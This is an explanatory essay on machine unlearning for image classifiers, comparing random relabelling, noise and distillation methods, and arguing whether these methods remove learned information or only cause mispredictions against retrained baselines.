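# Do wrong labels and noise make a model unlearn, or only mispredict?

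## The dispute and the terms it needs

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of some training data from a machine-learning model without retraining the whole model. The term dates from 2015. Researchers have since proposed many methods, but they still disagree about how to tell whether a method has worked. Much of the disagreement concerns a popular family of methods that train the model further on wrong labels, or on noise, for the data it should forget.

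An image classifier might learn from 50,000 labelled examples to sort small photographs into ten classes, including frogs, trucks and ships. If the owners of 100 of those photographs want the classifier to forget them, an engineer can give each one a new label, drawn at random from the nine wrong ones, and train the network a little longer on the result. A frog might be relabelled as a truck. The network, which had classified nearly all of the 100 correctly, might then get every one wrong, while its accuracy on other photographs hardly changes. Researchers call this procedure random labelling. *Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* (2026), a paper about computer hardware, lists it among the widely used techniques.

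It is harder to say what the network has forgotten. Suppose the classifier correctly labels 95 percent of photographs it has never seen. If the engineer had trained it from the start without the 100 photographs, it would have labeled about 95 of them correctly, because the other 49,900 are enough to learn what a frog looks like. A score of zero is therefore far lower than training without these photographs would have produced. Some researchers consider this difference a fault of the method, while others consider it the purpose.

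### The data and the standard of comparison

The 100 photographs are the *forget set*, the training examples whose influence the engineer wants to remove. The other 49,900 are the *retain set*. A *retrained model* is one trained from scratch on the retain set only. It is the usual standard of comparison because it cannot contain anything that came from the forget set. Two retrained models will differ a little because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, therefore train ten of them and compare an unlearned model with the whole group.

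What an error means depends on which examples are in the forget set. Removing the engineer's 100 photographs is *random-subset deletion*, because they are spread across all ten classes and the classifier must still recognise frogs in general. In *class deletion*, the engineer removes every frog from the training data. A model retrained without the label "frog" does not learn to predict it, so its accuracy on frogs is zero, and an unlearned model that also scores zero matches it.

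In random-subset deletion, zero accuracy on the forget set departs from the standard. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) states that when the forget set is drawn at random, the retrained model should perform on it much as it does on test data, meaning examples outside the training set. *Representation Unlearning* (2026) omits forget-set accuracy as a measure in this setting because the forgotten examples belong to classes the model keeps. In an intermediate case, the forget set is a related group within one class, such as the sharks within a class of fish. *Towards Natural Machine Unlearning* (2024) ranks random-subset deletion as the hardest of all because the examples are unrelated to one another and closely entangled with the data the model retains.

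*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) argues that unlearning should remove only the *additional* information in the forgotten data, the part that nobody could have inferred from the retain set. There can be such information to remove even if a retrained model would name most of the 100 photographs correctly. In the paper's example of a collection of faces, anyone can guess that a forgotten face had two eyes, and no procedure could or should remove that knowledge. But a network can also hold details about particular images, and one sign of this is that it is more confident about examples it trained on.

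That confidence makes a *membership inference* test possible, which uses a model's behaviour to guess whether an example was in its training data. The guess can do harm even when the example itself stays hidden. *Amnesiac Machine Learning* (Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh, 2020) describes a model that estimates bankruptcy risk. An attacker who learns that a person's record was used to train it may learn something about that person's financial history.

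### From photograph to answer

The dispute is about which part of the network has changed. A photograph of 32 by 32 pixels enters the network as 3,072 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. Successive layers recombine these numbers until, just before the end, the network has reduced them to a shorter list called the photograph's *representation*. In ResNet-18, a network that much of this research uses, this list has 512 numbers. Training tends to give frogs representations that resemble one another and differ from those of trucks, although no single number in the list means "frog".

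The final layer turns the representation into an answer. For each class k it holds a list of weights wₖ and a constant bₖ, and from the representation h it computes a score:

zₖ = wₖ · h + bₖ

The dot stands for multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A second formula, the softmax, converts the ten scores into ten probabilities that sum to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

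The class with the highest probability is the network's answer. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) calls the last one to three layers, which do the classifying, the *head*, and all the layers before them the *encoder*.

The two parts can change separately. Suppose a photograph of a frog gets a score of 8 for "frog", 2 for "truck" and 0 for each of the other eight classes. The softmax gives "frog" a probability of 99.5 percent. If an engineer then subtracts 10 from the constant for "frog" and changes nothing else, the score for "frog" falls to −2, its probability drops below 1 percent, and the network answers "truck" with a probability of about 48 percent. The representation is exactly the same as before, even though the network appears, from its answer, to have lost the ability to recognize a frog. Adding the 10 back restores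 the original answer.

Golatkar and colleagues make the same point with an example about handwritten digits. Recognition systems must stop naming the digit 9, so they leave it out of the list of possible outputs, and every image of a 9 now yields a random digit from 0 to 8. Golatkar and colleagues ask whether this is enough, since the system may still contain the information about 9 and merely suppress it.

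Subtracting from one constant would spoil the answer for every frog, so it suits only class deletion. To get 100 scattered photographs wrong and their near neighbours right, the engineer's further training has to make finer changes, which may be in the head, the encoder or both. Counting errors doesn't show where those changes are. Yong and colleagues therefore distinguish *output forgetting*, where a model's answers match those of retrained models, from a stricter kind that also requires its representations to match.

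A wrong output, whatever the model still encodes about the example, is a *misprediction*. The word leaves open whether any forgetting lies behind it.

### Where the goal came from

The term "machine unlearning" comes from *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning*, by Cao and Yang, then at Columbia University. Their first motive was privacy. The European Union's highest court had recently recognised a "right to be forgotten", and by October 2014 Google had removed 171,183 links from its search results under that ruling. Their second was security, since an attacker who slips false examples into a spam filter's training data can stop it from catching spam until the effect of those examples is removed. Their third was usefulness. A member of their laboratory had lent a laptop to a friend, who searched for the quiz show *Jeopardy!* on it, and the owner's phone kept receiving news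 about the show even after he deleted the search from his history.

The legal motive soon grew stronger. Article 17 of the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) entitles people to have an organisation erase their personal data "without undue delay" on certain grounds, such as withdrawn consent or unlawful processing. It has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and legal claims, and does not mention trained models. Graves and colleagues argue that deleting the stored data is not enough if an attacker can still extract information about it from a model trained on it.

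The request is easy to meet for some kinds of model. Cao and Yang worked with learning algorithms that depend on the training data only through a small number of sums. A simple spam filter, for example, may use only counts of how many spam messages contained a given word. To forget one message, the operator subtracts it from the counts and recomputes the probabilities, which gives the same result as retraining without it. Unlearning that matches retraining in this way is called *exact*. In one of Cao and Yang's tests, on a detector of malicious JavaScript, the subtraction took less than a second, while retraining took more than a day.

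A deep neural network has no such counts to correct. Graves and colleagues explain why one cannot simply subtract an example's contribution. If a network learns from three batches of data in turn and we then undo the second batch's change to its weights, the result differs from a network trained on only the first and third batches, because the third batch's change depended on the weights the second had left.

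Exact unlearning is still possible if one plans for it. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) describes a scheme that splits the training data into separate portions, trains one model on each and combines their answers, so that a deletion request requires retraining only one of the models. Few large models are built that way, so most research has gone into *approximate* unlearning, which adjusts the finished model until it resembles, at least in some respects, what retraining would have produced. Random labelling and the methods that use noise are both approximate. They generally come with no guarantee, so much depends on how one tests the result.

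As models grew, people wanted them to forget more kinds of things. Liu, a researcher at Stanford, divides the newer motives into two groups: withdrawing access, which covers private data and copyrighted text, and correcting the model, which covers outdated facts, toxic language and dangerous knowledge, such as how to make napalm. For a language model, the request often concerns a concept or a body of knowledge spread over an unknown number of documents, so there is no list of examples to delete. It is also hard to imagine what a model retrained without that knowledge would be like. Liu asks, for example, what a language model should think Joe Biden is, if not a politician.

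These purposes call for different outcomes. Someone who withdraws a photograph wants no trace of it to remain in the model, and cares little whether the model labels it a frog or a truck. An operator who removes mislabelled examples wants more correct answers, including on those examples. A developer who wants a model to unlearn how to make napalm wants it to fail when asked for instructions. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Cooper et al., 2025) makes a related distinction for generative AI, between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's outputs. Many discussions of unlearning conflate the two.

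### Three views of forgetting

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Unlearn*, make it the goal for the model to misclassify every example it is asked to forget. Golatkar and colleagues hold that the model must match one that never saw the data. *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) extends this standard to the model's behaviour on any input. Jang, Kim and Youn (2025), in *Learning to Rewind via Iterative Prediction of Past Weights for Practical Unlearning*, object that wrong labels add false knowledge without removing anything, so that the model comes close to "learning to malfunction".

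These views lead to three different verdicts on the 100 photographs. By the standard of Cha and colleagues, the engineer has succeeded completely. If the standard is a retrained model, the engineer has gone too far, because the network gets about 95 more answers wrong than the retrained model would. If Jang and colleagues are right, the network still has whatever it had learned from the photographs and has also learned 100 wrong labels.

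Whether a model should fail on forgotten data or treat it like any unfamiliar photograph depends partly on what "forget" ought to mean, and the answer may well differ between a private photograph and a recipe for napalm. Experiments alone cannot settle that question, but they can test the claim that wrong labels leave the old knowledge inside the network. Someone can also accept the retrained model as the standard and still think that wrong labels, if chosen more carefully than at random, are a reasonable way to get close to it.

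## How wrong labels and noise are used to make a model forget

All the methods in this family keep training the finished network, using the same procedure that taught it to recognise frogs. Training changes the weights in small steps that reduce a number called the *loss*. An engineer who wants the network to forget something changes the labels or images used to compute the loss.

For a classifier, the loss on a photograph x with the label y is usually the *cross-entropy*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the label:

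ℓ(y | x) = −log p_y

The network gave the photograph of a frog a score of 8 for "frog", 2 for "truck" and 0 for every other class. Under the true label the loss is 0.005, because the network is almost certain of the answer. Under the label "truck" the loss is 6.0. Training then pushes each score up or down by the difference between the probability the network gives that class and the target probability, which is 1 for "truck" and 0 for the rest. The push is 0.995 downwards for "frog", 0.998 upwards for "truck" and less than 0.001 for any other class. It passes back to the weights in the final layer and the encoder, but the loss does not specify which of these layers should change.

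### Random labelling

*Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* writes the objective of random labelling as a sum of two averages:

L = (average of ℓ(ỹ | x) over the forget set) + λ · (average of ℓ(y | x) over the retain set)

Here y is the true label, and ỹ is a label drawn uniformly at random from the wrong classes. The number λ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the training protects what the network should keep. With λ = 1, the engineer's 100 photographs count for as much as the other 49,900 together, so each has 499 times the weight of a retained photograph. If the engineer mixes the relabelled photographs back into the training data, every photograph counts equally, which is the same as setting λ = 499.

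Some versions set λ to zero and train on the relabelled forget set alone, a form Jang and colleagues credit to Hayase, Yasutomi and Katoh (2020). This is convenient when the rest of the data is gone or too large to process again, but the loss then has no term to preserve performance on the other photographs. *Decoupled Distillation to Erase* (2025) criticises relabelling methods in general for lacking explicit supervision over what the network should retain. Such a method also needs a rule for when to stop. Jang and colleagues warn that accuracy on retained and unseen data can otherwise fall to zero.

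Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Unlearning*, a survey of the field, that training on wrong labels might protect privacy because it scrambles the model's confidence, which attacks such as membership inference rely on.

### Two methods that share a name

Graves and colleagues proposed random labelling alongside a quite different method, and the names have caused some confusion. They call the relabelling method "Unlearning". To delete a class, they give each of its examples a random wrong label. To delete selected examples, they replace each one in the training data with a few copies that have random wrong labels. They then train the model on the altered data for a few iterations. The operator has to keep the sensitive data during this training, but Graves and colleagues point out that European rules allow up to a month for deletion.

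Their other method, "Amnesiac Unlearning", involves no wrong labels. A network learns from its data in small batches, and during the original training the operator records which examples were in each batch and how the batch changed the weights. When a deletion request arrives, the operator subtracts the changes from every batch that contained the data:

θ′ = θ − Σₛ Δₛ

In this formula, θ stands for the finished network's weights and Δₛ for the change that batch s made. Since later batches built on those changes, the result only approximates a retrained model. It also lacks whatever the network learned from the other examples in the same batches. If the engineer trained on the 50,000 photographs in batches of 100, the 100 to be forgotten would appear in about 90 of the 500 batches in every *epoch*, or pass through the data. Graves and colleagues therefore recommend the method for deleting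 a single person's record. When it affects many batches, the network needs some more training to recover. Storing the updates also takes a lot of space.

Later papers often use the name "Amnesiac" for the relabelling method. For example, Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2023), in *Can Bad Teaching Induce Forgetting?*, compare their method with "Amnesiac learning", which they describe as fine-tuning with random labels on the samples to be forgotten. Results reported under that name may therefore come from relabelling rather than from the method that uses stored updates.

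### What the network should answer, with ten classes

The way the engineer draws the labels determines the answer that the training aims for. Suppose a photograph of a frog carries the label k in a fraction qₖ of the epochs. Its average loss over many epochs is then:

−Σₖ qₖ log pₖ

This sum is lowest when pₖ = qₖ for every class, that is, when the network's probabilities match the frequencies of the labels. For ten classes the main cases are these:

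| How the engineer labels the frog | Best probability for "frog" | Best probabilities for the other classes | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new wrong label every epoch | 0 | 1/9 each | 2.20 |
| A new label every epoch, "frog" included | 1/10 | 1/10 each | 2.30 |
| Three copies with different wrong labels, never changed | 0 | 1/3 for each of the three | 1.10 |
| One wrong label, never changed | 0 | 1 for that label | 0 |

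The last row describes a network that classifies the frog as a truck with high confidence. The row above it is closer to what Graves and colleagues describe for selected examples, if they insert three copies of an example and the copies happen to get different labels. Tang and Khanna (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning*, describe random labelling in which the labels change every epoch, and say it aims to make the model guess at random.

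That is exactly right only if the true label can also be drawn. In the first row, the network spreads its probability evenly over nine classes and gives none to the true class, so anyone who can see all ten probabilities can identify it. To produce this output, the network must process the photograph quite differently from one it has no information about. Including "frog" in the draw removes this clue but slightly raises the loss.

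Tang and Khanna contrast random labelling, which gives training a definite target, with *gradient ascent*, which only raises the loss on the true label. That loss, −log p, grows without limit as p, the probability of the true label "frog", approaches zero, so gradient ascent never settles.

Training may not get close to that target. In *Random Relabeling for Efficient Machine Unlearning*, Li and Ghosh (2023) try to cancel each deleted example with one batch that contains it once under every wrong label. For ten classes that means nine copies, and the best answer is again 1/9 for each wrong class. They tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images, and deleted 600 of them one after another. The network still classified 97.67 percent of the deleted images correctly, whereas at the target it would have got them all wrong. A retrained model classified 99 percent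 of them correctly. On test images, the network's accuracy was 96.99 percent, compared with 99.14 percent for the retrained model. The updates were too few and too small to change most of the network's answers on the deleted images, and Li and Ghosh wanted them small to avoid damaging the rest of the network.

Li and Ghosh call the removal "self-explanatory" because the wrong labels counteract the earlier training. Their accuracy figures cannot confirm that the removal worked. After 100 deletions, the network and the retrained model both scored 99 percent on the deleted digits, but the original network had scored 99 percent too. A method that did nothing would therefore also have matched the retrained model.

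### Signal and noise

Tang and Khanna also work out what relabelling does to the weights of a much simpler network, with two layers and two classes. Each image in their model consists of P patches. One patch carries a signal φ, which is the same for all images of a class and has the opposite sign in the other class. The remaining patches contain random noise ξᵢ that is specific to image i. In photographs of frogs, the signal would be what the frogs have in common, and the noise would be details of a single picture, such as a leaf or a patch of mud.

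They then split the weights w of each of the network's filters into parts:

w = w₀ ± κ · φ/‖φ‖² + (1/(P−1)) · Σᵢ ζᵢ · ξᵢ/‖ξᵢ‖²

The starting weights are w₀, and the sign depends on the filter's class. The coefficient κ measures how strongly the filter has learned the shared signal, and ζᵢ measures how strongly it has memorised the noise in image i.

Retained images raise κ, and relabelled images lower it because their familiar signal is now paired with the wrong label. The update for κ is therefore a sum over the retained images minus a sum over the relabelled ones. The update for ζᵢ has no such subtraction, because the noise belongs to only one image. This update raises ζᵢ in the filters of the class given by the image's current label and lowers it in the filters of the other class.

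For the engineer's photographs, this means that labeling a frog as a truck slightly weakens the network's general grasp of frogs and links the leaf in that particular picture to "truck". For random-subset deletion, that is close to the reverse of what Golatkar and colleagues want, which is to keep what the network could have learned from the other frogs and remove what it could have learned only from this photograph. But the leaf does lose its link to "frog". The equations therefore show an old association fading while the network forms a new one from the same details, which partly supports both sides of the dispute.

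The model differs greatly from ResNet-18, however. It has only two classes, so each example has one possible wrong label, and the model cannot represent probability spread over nine wrong labels. Tang and Khanna use random labelling mainly to introduce the approach, and their theorems about test error concern gradient ascent.

### Wrong targets as a penalty

*Confusion-set regularisation* starts from ordinary training on the retain set and adds wrong targets as a penalty:

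L = (average loss on the retain set) + μ · (average loss on the confusion set)

The confusion set contains the forget-set examples with contradictory or noisy targets. Contradictory targets might label the same frog image once as a truck and once as a ship. No answer matches both labels, so the penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when the network gives each a probability of one half. A noisy target is a list of random probabilities in place of a single label. A *regularisation* term usually discourages something undesirable, such as very large weights, and here it discourages confident, correct answers on the forget set.

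The number μ sets how much accuracy on other data the engineer will risk to confuse the model. Dividing the whole loss by μ gives the formula for random labelling with λ = 1/μ. The two objectives therefore make the same trade-off, and any difference between them comes from the choice of targets.

The *interclass confusion test* has a similar name to confusion-set regularisation, but it is used to evaluate unlearning methods. Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022) designed it as a black-box test, which looks only at a model's outputs. Before the original training, the tester mislabels some examples of two classes as each other, so that the model learns to mix the classes up. The tester then applies an unlearning method to remove the effect of those examples, and the method succeeds if the confusion disappears. *A Unified Gradient-based Framework for Task-agnostic Continual Learning-Unlearning*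 (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses interclass confusion as a benchmark in this way. In confusion-set regularisation, by contrast, the engineer adds the wrong targets after the original training. *ConFUSE* uses the term "confusion-based" for a method that degrades the memory of models which many parties train together without sharing their data.

### The nearest wrong class

Some wrong labels require larger changes to the network than others. The photograph that scored 2 for "truck" and 0 for "ship" has a loss of 6.0 when labeled "truck" and 8.0 when labeled "ship". An engineer who wants to disturb the network as little as possible might therefore always choose the wrong class that the network already scores highest.

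*Boundary Unlearning*, which Chen and colleagues published in 2023, does this with a technique borrowed from attacks on image classifiers. According to Jang and colleagues, it finds the most attractive wrong label with the *fast gradient sign method*. That method calculates, for every pixel, whether making it slightly brighter or darker would increase the loss on the true label, and then moves all the pixels by a small amount ε in the harmful direction:

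x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ ℓ(y | x))

The altered frog image x′ looks almost the same to a person, but it may have crossed the boundary between "frog" and another class. If the network classifies x′ as "truck", the engineer labels the original photograph "truck" and trains on that. *CovarNav* skips the altered image and labels the original with the wrong class that the network gives the highest probability. It also restricts the direction of each update to avoid disturbing what the network has learned about the retained data.

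In both cases the label depends on how the network processes the photograph, so it is not random. If the engineer keeps the label fixed, the target is a confident wrong answer, as in the last row of the table. Choosing a near neighbour as the label reduces the change needed to reach that target, but does not make the answer less certain.

### A teacher that has learned nothing

Chundawat and colleagues replace the labels with another network's outputs. Their method has two teachers and a student that starts as a copy of the trained network. The "competent" teacher is the trained network itself, kept unchanged, and the "incompetent" teacher is an untrained network with random weights.

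The student learns to imitate the competent teacher on retained examples and the incompetent one on forgotten examples. To measure how far it is from a teacher, Chundawat and colleagues use the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart:

KL(T ‖ S) = Σₖ tₖ log(tₖ/sₖ)

Here tₖ and sₖ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class k. With u = 1 for a forgotten example and u = 0 for a retained one, the loss is:

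L = (1 − u) · KL(T_competent ‖ S) + u · KL(T_incompetent ‖ S)

In most of the image experiments, the student makes one pass over the whole forget set and 30 percent of the retain set. Chundawat and colleagues report that this is about 70 times faster than retraining.

With ten classes, the untrained teacher gives each class a probability of about 10 percent, so the target is almost the same as in the table's second row. But the student receives all ten probabilities at once, so it does not have to average over many random labels. On retained data, the student learns the competent teacher's answers, including its mistakes, instead of the true labels.

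The incompetent teacher seems to contribute only nearly equal probabilities. Chundawat and colleagues made a ResNet-34 forget photographs of rockets within a broader class of vehicles. Its accuracy on rockets fell from 88 percent to 1 percent with an untrained ResNet-34 as the teacher, to 15 percent with a smaller untrained network, ResNet-18, and to 5 percent with a program, in place of a network, that gave every class the same probability plus a little random noise. A retrained model scored 4 percent. For mushrooms within a class of vegetables, the ResNet-18 did best on this measure and the program worst, so there is no clear pattern in which teacher works best. Chundawat and colleagues also tried a teacher trained a little on retained data, which brings the target closer to how a model treats unfamiliar images.

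The same target can lead to very different results. When a ResNet-18 was made to forget rockets, its accuracy on them dropped from 82 percent to 2. When it was made to forget babies, which belonged to a broader class of people, its accuracy on them fell only from 93 percent to 77, although the untrained teacher had learned nothing about either. Retrained models scored 3 percent on rockets and 82 percent on babies. A plausible reason is that training on the retained photographs of boys, girls, men and women reinforced the student's classification of babies as people, while the other vehicles did little to help it classify rockets. One short pass of training was not enough to overcome this effect, so the student's accuracy on babies ended up near the retrained model's and far from the untrained teacher's.

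### Noise in place of the image

"Noise" means several things in research on unlearning. Some methods add random noise to the weights in amounts that allow a mathematical guarantee, and some methods for language models push the inner representations towards random vectors. In UNSIR, which Tarun, Chundawat and colleagues introduced in 2021, the noise is an artificial image. To make a model forget frogs, for example, the method keeps the label "frog" but pairs it with this image instead of a picture of a frog.

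The engineer first freezes the network's weights and starts from an image of random pixel values. The usual training procedure then adjusts the pixels so that the loss for "frog" becomes as large as possible:

N* = the image N that maximises ℓ(frog | N)

The network assigns the resulting pattern almost no probability of being a frog. In the *impair* step, the engineer unfreezes the weights and trains the network to classify such patterns as frogs. This requires large changes to the weights that the network had used to recognise real frogs. Xu and colleagues describe the effect of the noise as roughly the opposite of the effect of the forgotten data. The changes also reduce accuracy on other classes, so in the *repair* step the engineer trains the network on retained photographs until that accuracy recovers.

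Making the noise takes extra time, as Xu and colleagues note, but it requires only the name of the class, not the forgotten photographs. Because the noise is made from the class name alone, the method can delete only whole classes. Noise made for the frog class represents frogs in general, so it cannot single out 100 photographs scattered across ten classes.

Chundawat and colleagues later compared UNSIR with their two-teacher method on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. After UNSIR removed one class, a ResNet-18 got every photograph of that class wrong, as did a retrained model. Its accuracy on the other nine classes was 71.1 percent, against 78.3 percent for the retrained model. This loss of seven points suggests that the repair was incomplete, though Chundawat and colleagues call the results "quite similar". With the two teachers, the network scored 78.5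 percent on the nine classes and still recognised 4.2 percent of the photographs from the forgotten class. UNSIR's result on the forgotten class is closer to that of retraining, because the untrained teacher still gives that class one tenth of the probability.

### Changing only some of the weights

The methods so far may alter any weight in the network. SalUn, which Fan and colleagues proposed in 2023, first selects the weights that matter most for the forget set and keeps the others fixed. It measures how strongly the loss on the forget set depends on each weight θⱼ, and compares the result with a threshold γ:

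mⱼ = 1 if |∂L_F/∂θⱼ| ≥ γ, and 0 otherwise

Here L_F is the loss on the forget set under its original labels. The engineer then applies random labelling as usual but multiplies each weight's update by mⱼ, so that weights below the threshold do not change. Jang and colleagues describe SalUn as an add-on that also works with other unlearning methods. Huang and colleagues' mathematical framework also separates the selection of weights from the direction training moves them. The selection changes where the network stores the wrong answer but not the answer itself.

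Jang and colleagues used random labelling, Boundary Unlearning and SalUn to make a model forget half of CIFAR-10's training photographs, without using the other half. They stopped each method once its error rate on the forgotten half reached that of a retrained ResNet-18, about 8 percent. Accuracy on test photographs was then 83.6 percent for random labelling, 83.7 for Boundary Unlearning and 84.5 for SalUn, compared with 91.5 for the retrained model. In this rather severe test, choosing labels or weights carefully gained less than one percentage point over random labelling, and all three methods scored seven to eight points below retraining.

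*Parameter Efficient Machine Unlearning on Hybrid Resistive Memory based Compute-in-Memory Accelerators* restricts the changes much further, because rewriting the weights is expensive on the hardware it studies. Its method freezes every original weight, adds the product of two small matrices, and trains only those:

W = W₀ + BA

The paper applies random labelling in this form to a network that identifies speakers by their voices. Afterwards, the network's final activations for the forgotten speaker overlap with those for two others, so it can no longer tell them apart reliably. But the original weights W₀ have not changed, so resetting the two small matrices fully restores the network's ability to recognise the speaker. The paper therefore presents its unlearning as a practical way to suppress particular behaviours, not as a formal guarantee of privacy.

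## The case for misprediction as the goal

Graves and colleagues introduced random labelling to defend against attackers. They wanted to "muddy the model's understanding" of the sensitive data until the model retained nothing meaningful about it. They assumed the attacker has the current model's weights but no earlier version of them, and tried two attacks on ResNet-18 networks.

A *model inversion* attack tries to reconstruct what a class looks like. The attacker starts with an image of faint random noise and repeatedly changes each pixel in the direction that makes the network more confident that the image belongs to the class. Someone who does not know what the class stands for may learn it from the resulting picture. When Graves and colleagues used random labelling to make a network forget the handwritten digit 3, the pictures almost immediately lost any useful resemblance to a 3. When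 they instead continued to train the network on the other nine digits, the pictures were still somewhat recognisable after ten epochs. They judged the pictures by eye because they knew of no good measure of recognisability.

Graves and colleagues tested membership inference on CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in a hundred classes. They trained 16 "shadow" models on data they knew, and used those models' output probabilities to teach an attack model to tell training examples from others. Before unlearning, the attack identified 97.5 percent of the target examples as training data. After one epoch with wrong labels, it identified none. But continued training without the examples also reduced the figure, to 9 percent after one epoch, 6 percent after two and zero after three. A zero on this test is therefore weak evidence for the wrong-label method in particular. They also caution that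 such attacks are "not methods of measuring how much information has been retained".

### A "stronger goal"

Cha and colleagues argue that a network can still infer much about an example from similar ones after the example's influence has been undone. They therefore call misclassifying every forgotten example a "stronger goal" than undoing past influence.

They cite Graves and colleagues as evidence that undoing past influence can leak information, but the "naive retraining" in those experiments was the continued training described above, not training from scratch. The experiments therefore cannot show that a model retrained from scratch leaks information, and the case for the stronger goal depends on the argument about similar examples.

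Cha and colleagues give two losses, each averaged over the forget set:

L_misclassify = −ℓ(y | x)

L_relabel = ℓ(y* | x)

The first is gradient ascent on the true label y. The second trains the model towards a new label y*, chosen separately for each image. If y* is a random wrong label, this is random labelling with a fixed label. The second can also correct mistakes, and Cha and colleagues used it this way on photographs that a network had misclassified with high confidence.

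They assume that the engineer no longer has the retain set, so they add two regularisers to protect what the network knows about it. The first uses slightly altered copies of the forgotten photographs. For a frog, the method picks another class at random, such as "truck", adjusts the pixels until the network leans towards that answer, and then trains on the altered picture with the label "truck". Such alterations contain features that the network associates with trucks, so 20 of them per photograph serve as a rough substitute for the missing data. The second regulariser is a penalty on changes to the weights:

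Σᵢ (1 − Ωᵢ) · (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²

Here θᵢ⁰ is a weight's value before unlearning, and Ωᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the network's outputs on the forgotten photographs depend on that weight. The penalty is therefore large for changing a weight that has little effect on those outputs.

The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 test photographs, in percent, after a ResNet-18 was trained to misclassify between 16 and 256 training photographs. The original network scored 92.6.

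| Photographs to forget | Gradient ascent alone | With altered images | With altered images and weight penalty | Trained with the retain set available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15.9 | 65.1 | 79.7 | 90.2 |
| 64 | 9.3 | 62.2 | 67.1 | 91.0 |
| 128 | 7.1 | 49.5 | 50.8 | 89.4 |
| 256 | 6.5 | 36.7 | 45.4 | 38.6 |

With both regularisers, the network misclassified every forgotten photograph in all four cases. But forgetting 16 of the 50,000 photographs lowered test accuracy by 13 points, and forgetting 256 roughly halved it. The last column shows what Cha and colleagues call the oracle, which trains normally on the retain set while applying gradient ascent to the forget set. It collapses at 256 photographs, probably more because gradient ascent's loss has no limit than because the goal is misprediction. When they trained an oracle towards fixed wrong labels instead, its test accuracy at 256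 photographs was still 87.5 percent, although it predicted the new labels for only 77 percent of those photographs.

The loss of accuracy was also large in a test closer to a real privacy request. Cha and colleagues trained a network on about 20,000 faces to sort people into three age groups, then made it forget individual faces. Forgetting one face lowered test accuracy from 87.1 to 82.2 percent, and forgetting 16 lowered it to 54.4 percent. Guessing would score about 33 percent. The loss is larger when requests arrive over time. On CIFAR-100, forgetting 128 photographs at once lowered test accuracy from 77.1 to 58.4 percent, but forgetting them eight at a time lowered it to 36.9 percent.

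Cha and colleagues also compared the altered network's activations on forgotten CIFAR-10 photographs with the original network's. The activations were similar in the earlier layers but differed from about the tenth layer onwards, so in this case, at least, the change was not confined to the final layer.

### Making forgotten data inert

Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *OPC*, also do not treat the retrained model as a limit. They continue unlearning after accuracy on the forget set has dropped below the retrained model's, as long as accuracy on other data holds up. In an August 2026 revision, retitled *One-Point Contraction*, they call this "Efficacy-Prioritized Unlearning" and want forgotten data to become "fundamentally inert". They criticise conventional methods for often failing to cause "true malfunctionality" on scattered examples, which is nearly the same word that Jang and colleagues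 had used as a complaint.

A frog that the network confidently calls a truck is not inert in this sense. Jung and colleagues want the network to have no preference at all, and their loss aims for that directly:

L = (average of ℓ(y | x) over the retain set) + (average of ‖z(x)‖ over the forget set)

Here z(x) is the list of scores for an image, and ‖z(x)‖ is its length, the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Jung and colleagues prove that the network's prediction must be uncertain when ‖z(x)‖ is small. With ten classes, the softmax gives each class 10 percent if all the scores are zero, and no class can receive more than about 24 percent if the length is 1.

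An untrained teacher provides nearly the same target, but Jung and colleagues want the representation to shrink towards zero along with the scores. They argue that a network with equal probabilities and an intact representation is merely "confused". They consider failure on the forgotten data necessary for forgetting, but not proof of it.

They tested the method by making ResNet-18 networks forget a random tenth of their training data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the forgotten photographs fell to 84.2 percent, compared with 90.8 for a retrained model. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, it fell to 7.5 percent, compared with 92.9, while accuracy on test images was 92.6 percent, almost the same as the retrained model's. The method therefore came close to its aim on SVHN but not on CIFAR-10.

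### A score for resembling a random model

Chundawat and colleagues designed a measure of forgetting for cases where nobody can afford a retrained model for comparison. Their *zero retrain forgetting* score, or ZRF, compares the unlearned model's probabilities M(x) with those of an untrained network T(x) on the n forgotten examples:

ZRF = 1 − (1/n) · Σᵢ JS(M(xᵢ), T(xᵢ))

JS is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which measures how far two sets of probabilities lie from their average m = (M + T)/2:

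JS(M, T) = ½ · KL(M ‖ m) + ½ · KL(T ‖ m)

A score near 1 means the model's answers on the forgotten data look like those of an untrained network. If the untrained network gives all classes equal probability, a model that is 99.5 percent sure a frog is a truck gets the same score as one that is 99.5 percent sure it is a frog. The score therefore rises as the model becomes less certain, whether or not its answers are wrong.

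Chundawat and colleagues consider the ideal score to be the one a retrained model would get, not 1. Failing that, the target is the model's own score on test data. They imagine a model that has to forget photographs of Boeing aircraft but keep those of other aeroplanes. It should still call most Boeings aeroplanes. If it calls them animals or vegetables, it has only learned to be "consistently incorrect".

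Their results overshoot this target. On rockets, the original ResNet-18 had a ZRF of 0.87 and a retrained model 0.93, but the student taught by two teachers scored 0.99. On babies, the scores were 0.84, 0.87 and 0.98. Chundawat and colleagues nevertheless cite the 0.99 as a sign of effective forgetting. The high score is unsurprising, since they trained the student to imitate an untrained network. Researchers who treat a higher ZRF as better are in effect adopting a goal that the metric's designers reject.

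### What a person who asks to be forgotten wants

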